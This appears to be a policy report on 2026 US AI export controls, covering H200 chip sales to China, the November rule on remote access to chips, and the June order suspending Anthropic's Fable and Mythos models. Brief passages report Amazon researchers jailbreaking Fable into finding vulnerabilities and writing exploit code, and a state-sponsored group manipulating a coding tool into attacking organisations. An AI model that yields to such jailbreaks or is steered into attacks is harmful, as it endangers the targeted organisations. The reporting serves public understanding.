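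Few H200s reached China at first. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten companies had permission to buy the chip but that none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Several other large companies later received similar numbers.

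### Beijing's limits

By then, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running the models, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In effect, China was now licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

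Many H200s apparently ended up in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 were in storage there, waiting for Beijing's approval. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips there had already passed the American checks. Companies could not easily use the chips in Hong Kong because the city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

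The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, but the $2.4 billion in the accounts would buy only about 80,000. NVIDIA may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales yet, or the 600,000 estimate may be too high. The figure of 80,000 fits better with reports that several companies received about 10,000 each.

Chinese companies wanted more chips. By the end of October, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful NVIDIA graphics card that complied with the US rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

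On 17 November NVIDIA announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA's board had just created a committee on national security and export controls, so pressure in Washington may have contributed to the halt, along with Beijing's limits.

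### When the buyer's government does not want to keep buying

Too few H200s reached China to show whether sales delay domestic chip production. Testing this would require several years of large deliveries and a way to estimate how much Huawei would have expanded without them. The assumption that China would keep buying if the United States kept selling proved wrong before the effect on production could be tested.

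Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, which made it easy to overlook that Beijing could block the imports. An AI company wants the best available hardware this year, while its government may accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a rival. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to make its own.

Beijing's refusal is also some evidence for the theory behind the sales. Chinese officials, like Sacks, seem to have believed that unlimited imports would take customers from domestic chipmakers. They may have misjudged the size of the effect, but they had strong reasons to think about it carefully.

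Beijing allowed some H200 imports for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. In terms of the model, it chose the purchases with the lowest s. If it had refused all imports, China would at least have gone without the computing power. Washington could cap sales, but it could not make China buy the chips that would most displace Chinese production.

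## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Chinese companies that could not import enough H200s could rent them in data centres in Malaysia, Norway or Texas, along with newer chips that the United States does not sell to China at all. US export law generally allowed this until 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires licences for the chips in many of the foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers.

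### From territory to ownership

The October 2022 chip controls depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could still have one delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route with a rule issued in October 2023. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply listed chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company operates. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

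In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left exporters unsure whether the parts of the rule restating older BIS guidance still applied. In May 2026 BIS confirmed in new guidance that the headquarters requirement still applied.

The ownership test applies to whoever receives the chips, and a company that rents computing power receives only the results of its computations. A Chinese AI company needed a licence to put 10,000 H100s in a building in Malaysia if its own subsidiary bought them, but a Malaysian-owned company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent all of them to the Chinese company.

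### Why renting a chip was not an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly allowed a company to host software on an American server for foreigners to use, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

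This follows from how the law defines an export. The machine stays where it is, and the customer learns nothing about how to build it. BIS also wrote the first opinion three years before neural networks trained on graphics chips began to win image-recognition contests, so probably nobody there was thinking about AI training.

Chinese companies used the gap. iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the US Entity List, rented access to NVIDIA's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. When BIS issued the headquarters requirement in 2023, it left computing services uncontrolled but asked for public comments on them. In May 2025 it still allowed ordinary commercial training, but warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign data centre would train models for a Chinese company and that the models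 would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

### Megaspeed

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of also diverting NVIDIA chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and NVIDIA put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through it to Malaysia. Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions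 on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports that the executive had helped to broker $12 billion in chip deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed.

The allegations cover both renting computing power to Chinese companies, which was generally legal, and shipping the chips to China without a licence, which was already a crime. The suspected diversion is therefore better evidence for closer control of chip sales to South-East Asia than for a control on rental. It still bears on rental, because the case for allowing rental assumes that the company renting out the chips is honest.

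The affair also affected who wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Days later, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen this happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

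### The licence requirement in section 744.24

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Suppliers need a licence to export, reexport or transfer listed AI chips, or computers containing them, if they know the items will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. The section also covers related software and technology, but not the high-bandwidth memory in entry 3A090.c, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials review licence applications case by case.

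"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners from the listed countries. The control also covers indirect access, so going through a third party, as iFlyTek did, would not avoid it.

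A volume is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the TPP scores of the chips. Dividing by the score of each chip gives the number a data centre can provide before it needs a licence:

- H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- B200, from the newer Blackwell generation: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

NVIDIA's standard servers hold eight chips, so this is about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. The H100s would need roughly a megawatt, including cooling, and have about 1 per cent of the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

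The threshold limits how much computing power customers can use at once, not the total they use over time. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. This is just under two months of continuous work. With 757 chips, it would have taken about five months if the work were divided as efficiently. A company willing to wait could therefore still train a model like V3 below the threshold. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power, so the threshold seriously limits their training.

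BIS also tried to stop operators from splitting a large service into small ones. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" data centres, meaning sites that operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s had no such rule for clusters.

How to count several customers is less clear. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. An operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, would need to know whether BIS adds their computing power together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for public comment. It also suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

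### Later changes, existing services and exceptions

A data centre can change its customers after it receives its chips. The EAR already defines a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and section 744.24 relies on this definition. If an Indonesian operator bought 1,000 used H100s to serve local banks and two years later wanted to rent them all to a Chinese AI company, it would need a licence first. The rental would count as a transfer even though the chips would not move and the operator had no part in the original export.

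There is also no *de minimis* exemption. Normally, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, usually up to 25 per cent. Under the new section, a listed American chip stays under control even after a foreign company builds it into another product. The exemption would rarely have covered AI servers, because AI chips usually account for most of their cost.

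Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that continues the service without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is weaker than calling the service a violation, probably because an operator that keeps serving an old customer has not exported or transferred anything new. But it may be enough to make operators comply, because a data centre that cannot buy more chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

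BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users, because it considers them less of a national security threat. The exception presumably lets a Chinese company like ByteDance keep renting chips abroad to run its video feeds. But a large recommender is a neural network that runs on the same chips as a chatbot, and a company may train both, so the operator would have to find out which one the customer is running. Officials who inspected supercomputers in the 1990s had the same problem.

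Shipments that were already on their way on 19 November can still arrive without a new licence until 21 December, under certain conditions.

### A control on hardware instead of services

BIS left most of the 2009 interpretation in place and made the rental of a chip relevant to whether somebody may ship it. It did not try to list computing services and require a licence for each rental contract, probably because its legal authority mainly concerns items and their movement. Whether BIS may regulate remote access itself is disputed, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* refers to "what many perceive to be a gap" in its powers.

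The approach also gives foreign cloud companies a practical reason to comply. A company might ignore an American law about its customers, but it needs more chips, and those come from a few suppliers that obey US export rules. The US can therefore use its influence over chip production to influence who may rent a chip in a third country.

Several kinds of remote use remain outside the control:

- **Data centres in the United States.** A chip that stays in Texas is not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so section 744.24 apparently does not apply when its owner rents it to a Chinese company.
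- Chips below the listing thresholds, such as the H20.
- Services below 12,000,000 TPP. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, as long as their sites are not linked.
- Companies that have really moved their headquarters and ultimate parent out of the listed countries, even if their founders and engineers are Chinese.

The gap for American data centres looks strange because it apparently lets a Chinese company rent 2,000 H100s more freely in Texas than in Norway. It is easier to defend if the aim is to keep the hardware where American officials can watch it, because they can subpoena an operator in Texas, and anyone who secretly shipped the servers to China would be breaking American law on American soil. But if the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, the location of the chips hardly matters.

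### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The remote access control would achieve little if operators could physically move the chips to China. The same rule therefore requires a licence for listed chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even in small quantities or for data centres with no Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

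Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. They are not exempt from section 744.24. The combined effect is easiest to see in examples:

| Owner and location of data centre | Customer | Licence needed to supply the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company, Norway | Chinese AI company using 2,000 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |
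| Norwegian company, Norway | Chinese AI company using 500 H100s | No |
| Chinese company, Norway | Its own staff | Yes, under the headquarters requirement |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| American company, Malaysia | Malaysian banks | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company, Malaysia | Chinese AI company using 2,000 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |
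| American company, Texas | Chinese AI company using 2,000 H100s | Apparently not |

A Malaysian company could reasonably complain about the fourth and fifth rows, because it needs a licence to serve the same banks that its American competitor can serve without one. BIS may trust American companies more because it can punish them more easily, but the exemption also helps them win business.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It plans to watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. In the 1990s BIS could not count on allies to enforce its reexport rules, but it now expects countries that want AI chips to cooperate.

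### Whether to allow rented access

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an influential argument for supervised access in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power verify customers' identities, as banks do, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. They thought this would allow more precise controls than limits on chip sales, because regulators could restrict how much computing power customers use and suspend access at any time.

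A comparison with the H200 sales clearly supports the argument, because an operator in Norway can cut off a Chinese customer the same afternoon, while the United States can't take back chips in Hangzhou. The January 2026 rule on H200s (Federal Register, 2026) also requires screening of remote users, but it relies on the Chinese buyer to do it. A Norwegian operator seems a better choice because it could lose its licence.

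The main objection is that a customer keeps any model it has already trained. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which a customer could download in an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the operator closes the account the next day, the customer can still run the model on Chinese chips for years. To prevent this, the operator would have to notice the problem during the training run, and even then the customer may have saved an earlier version.

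This objection is much stronger for training than for running a finished model. A company that serves its users from rented chips needs them every day, so a cut-off would hurt it immediately. A government might therefore let Chinese companies rent chips to run models but not to train them. BIS did not make this distinction, and its stated concern covers both uses, since both can support weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The size threshold still affects training more, because training needs many chips that constantly exchange data, while a company running a model can divide its users among separate sites.

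Supervision is also harder than the comparison with banks suggests. An operator knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it may know little about what the customer is training, and many customers would refuse to let it look. It also earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, an operator can itself take part in evading the controls.

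Supporters of the rule put more weight on consistency. If the United States withholds a chip because of what a Chinese company could do with it, they see little sense in letting the company do the same thing remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls rented computing "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the House committee chair who had objected to the H20 sales, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years.

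The United States no longer withholds all powerful chips from China. It had been licensing H200s for sale to the mainland on the theory that dependence on American hardware would slow Chinese chip production. Renting out remote access to chips creates the same dependence without giving China any hardware, and Beijing cannot stop it at customs as it stopped the H200s. Anyone who accepts the argument for the sales should therefore prefer renting, at least for work that does not leave the customer with a trained model. Those who reject the argument because China gets the computing power immediately have a good reason to restrict both sales and rentals.

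Whether the rule pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Since its output is small and much of it already has buyers, most companies that lose rented chips will probably have less computing power for some time. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks they may train their models in China and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Training in China would rely on smuggled and licensed NVIDIA chips as well as domestic ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached the country, which would be roughly a million H100s.

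### Costs and disputed past deployments

SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled in the two weeks or so after the rule. It reported that NVIDIA had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks had put related loans on hold. Companies that delayed business may only be waiting for licences, so the lasting loss could be much smaller.

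The older industry objection is that such controls also hold back American companies. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepted that restricting remote access would probably hinder foreign adversaries, but warned that it would also limit innovation in the United States. It seems more convincing about the cost of checking customers than about innovation. Chips were scarce in 2026, so a cloud company that lost Chinese customers could rent its chips to somebody else.

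The law firm Morrison Foerster has a more specific complaint, that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those data centres were legal under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the rule changed the law and their operators only have to comply from now on. If some of them already needed licences, their owners, suppliers and perhaps lenders could face penalties, possibly large ones, for deals they made years ago.

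The companies have a fair argument that they relied on BIS's published view. But that view concerned the sale of computing capacity and did not cover every related transaction. A landlord that held chips in name only, while a Chinese company paid for them and controlled the building, might have breached the headquarters requirement even before November 2026. Whether the companies broke the rules probably depends on the details of each contract.

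### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, it would give BIS authority over foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. BIS could then regulate the access itself without having to establish that the chip was exported or transferred.

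The act would matter most for data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 apparently leaves out. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill would clarify that some foreign access to American-hosted computing falls under export controls. The act would also give BIS a firmer basis for acting against services that were already running when a rule took effect. It is not limited to AI chips, so BIS could apply it to other controlled items usable over a network, such as chip design software.

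This breadth worries cloud companies, which have worked for nearly two decades on the understanding that computing power is not an export. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* advises them to expect more scrutiny of foreign customers, and to verify identities and document individual transactions. A chip exporter handles a limited number of large orders, while a cloud company may open thousands of accounts a day. The compliance burden would therefore depend largely on whether BIS set a threshold like the one in section 744.24 or tried to cover small customers too.

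The Senate version has two Republican sponsors, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic ones, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. In mid-November ABC News reported only that the bill had passed the House. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it and the President signs it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

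## The June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable and Mythos. This restricted a service directly, whereas the November 2026 rule controls the chips behind a computing service. Anthropic kept the models on servers under its control and sent customers only answers to their requests, so the department could end foreign use within hours and had nothing to recover from the customers. Almost none of them could have built a comparable model.

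### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

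Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on 12 June 2026. BIS had sent NVIDIA such letters about chips for China, but this one had no country limit. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

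HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Checking who logs in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into their own software, which passes on requests automatically. A Canadian employee of an American bank might use Fable through the bank's software without Anthropic knowing the employee exists.

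Lutnick first eased the requirement on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he lifted the Mythos requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the Mythos list "at any time".

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments Lutnick cited: Anthropic would look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department can reimpose the requirement if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change. These terms concern how Anthropic operates more than where it exports its models.

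Fable became available again on 1 July with an extra filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Whether an answer is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

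Neither ground fits well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, while the letter also covered Canada and France. Mayer Brown accepted that the intelligence risk had some basis in the public record, but called a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. Section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it.

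A more basic problem is that the customer may not have received any controlled item, so there may have been no shipment or release of technology to license. Since 2009, BIS had classified the use of hosted software as a service, as it had with rented chips. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule excluded "theoretical or potential access" from the meaning of release, because such access does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable a question does not see its code or internal design.

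The department has two possible replies. One is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code.

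The analogy is useful but limited, because BIS chose to exclude object code and could choose differently for AI models. The distillation argument justifies limits only on customers who send millions of questions, which few users need to do. Distillation is still one way that using a model can help a customer produce one, because the customer can train a rival model on the answers.

The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the EAR's definition of technology could cover output that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack. If an engineer needs a licence to email certain instructions abroad, it would be odd to let a company send the same instructions through a model without one.

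This theory covers only dangerous answers, which most users were not requesting. Rozenshtein thought that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not identify any particular output.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The pending Remote Access Security Act supports the sceptics, because the House would have had less reason to pass it if BIS already had this power. But legislators sometimes put an existing power into law to settle a dispute about it. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the requirement struck down. The department withdrew the requirement a week later.

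### Model weights and the brief life of ECCN 4E091

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without its developer, retrain it for other purposes and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot see this or take the copy back. A customer who can use the model but does not have its weights continues to depend on the developer, which can refuse individual requests.

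Weights do not give their holder everything needed to produce a model. The holder can adapt and copy the model freely, but does not receive the training data, the training software or the experience of the people who made it. The customer of a black-box enrichment plant is in a similar position, able to run the centrifuges but not build better ones, although that customer cannot copy the plant as easily as the holder can copy the weights.

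BIS had tried to control weights before it tried to control access. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. For a sense of scale, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would take nearly ten months to do that many:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 25 million seconds

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the entry did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or closed models weaker than the best open ones. The second exclusion worked as an automatic test of foreign availability, since a buyer who was refused such a model could have downloaded a better open one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also send controlled weights abroad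 under a licence exception, though not to embargoed countries.

Exporters never had to comply with the entry on weights, because the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS did not remove the entry from the regulations until 19 November 2026, so it was still there in June 2026, when the department was enforcing a control on access that it had not published.

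Reviving 4E091 would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. As Rozenshtein noted, a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. The June letter also affected these employees until the exemption two weeks later.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open weights escaped control because nobody can contain them once they are public. This gives governments good practical reasons to concentrate on closed models, but it has the odd result that the developers who keep the most control over their models are the most exposed to a sudden order.

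### A private letter compared with a published entry

Kessler defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. The hearing was about his agency's budget, and his prepared statement in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) did not mention Anthropic, but members asked about the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

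The differences from an ordinary list entry are roughly these:

| | The June 2026 letter | A published list entry |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Private, with about 90 minutes to comply | Public text, sometimes in force on the day of publication |
| Scope | Two named models from one company | Every item that meets the description |
| Interagency review | None | Required for emerging technologies under section 4817 |
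| How to object | Talks with the department, or a lawsuit | Public comments, or a lawsuit |

BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on 16 November and put it into force three days later, allowing 60 days for comments afterwards. Three days is much longer than the 90 minutes' notice given in June, but neither gives a company time to argue before it has to comply.

The letter's scope probably matters more. The letter to Anthropic set no threshold, so OpenAI could not learn from it whether its own models were too dangerous to offer abroad. A chip designer, by contrast, can check a product's TPP against 3A090 to find out whether it needs a licence. Anthropic said the standard behind the letter would essentially halt new releases of the most advanced models if applied to every developer. The department did not apply it to every developer, which raises a separate concern about fairness.

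After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said the government makes its own assessments, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Even if a private assessment is sound, a company can't easily respond to it without seeing it, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

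In an emergency, officials can use letters to act the same day, without publishing a description of the weakness that worries them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has often used letters as a first step towards public rules. Mayer Brown suggested that, as a next step, BIS could work out which technical features worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no entry yet.

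Kessler was less keen. He expected more rules on releasing advanced models, but told the committee he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". For now he relied on an executive order of 2 June, which lets developers volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not volunteer. A developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary this is. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

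In August, five senators asked for a firmer procedure. They wanted to know what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and how to appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

### What the shutdown did to allied users

The order had no exemption for allies, and the first relief went to American organisations. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Companies that used Fable through the large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, so buying from a different reseller did not protect them.

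The direct damage was probably limited. Fable had been public for only three days, which gave businesses little time to become dependent on it, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed online. The loss was more serious for security teams abroad that needed the strongest model available, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to reverse the order.

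What foreign governments learned from the episode may matter more than what their companies lost. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, make the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Attackers are starting to use advanced AI, so defenders increasingly need it too.
2. Nearly every country gets the best models from foreign companies.
3. The June order showed that the supplier's government can cut off access within days, allies included.
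4. **Thus:** other governments have a security reason to secure systems that nobody abroad can switch off.

They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe and China developed alternatives, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS system. Together the three spent tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington, because a promise not to cut off access is never fully credible.

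The comparison works better for motive than for feasibility. A navigation system that works in 2026 will still be useful in 2036, while a model can fall well behind within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

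Large budgets have not freed national AI projects from dependence on foreign suppliers. About 70 per cent of the projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and accepts American export conditions. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on a model that Washington can switch off may therefore still need chips whose export Washington can block.

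Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries keep copies of open-weight models within their borders, with enough computers to run them, rather than train leading models themselves. Nobody can revoke a copy that is already on a government's own servers. This would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best open models are often Chinese, which raises separate concerns, and they are weaker at cybersecurity work. British and American government testers assessed one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July 2026. On 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. It broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run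 Kimi K3, so a downloaded copy is little use without fairly expensive hardware.

China could also keep its next models closed, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. These risks are a reason to store the weights in advance rather than rely on a website to keep offering them.

It is too early to say whether the June order changed what governments buy. Many of the national programmes in the paper began before the order, including the UAE's investments and the British unit that started funding domestic AI companies in April. The five senators noted that the share price of one restricted Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the shutdown. That is some evidence of what investors expected, but it doesn't show how many customers moved. The paper acknowledges that it generalises from a single case.

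### The security case for the order

The government had a serious concern. Fable and Mythos were the same model, and Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. On this view, the seriousness of the flaws that Amazon's researchers found mattered less, because a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one.

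Foreign intelligence services had already used Anthropic's products. In 2025 the company found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but the case supports the diversion risk in Lutnick's letter better than anything he made public about Fable.

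Officials say they tried other means before imposing the controls. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French legal scholar Théodore Christakis argued that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response, but that it should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

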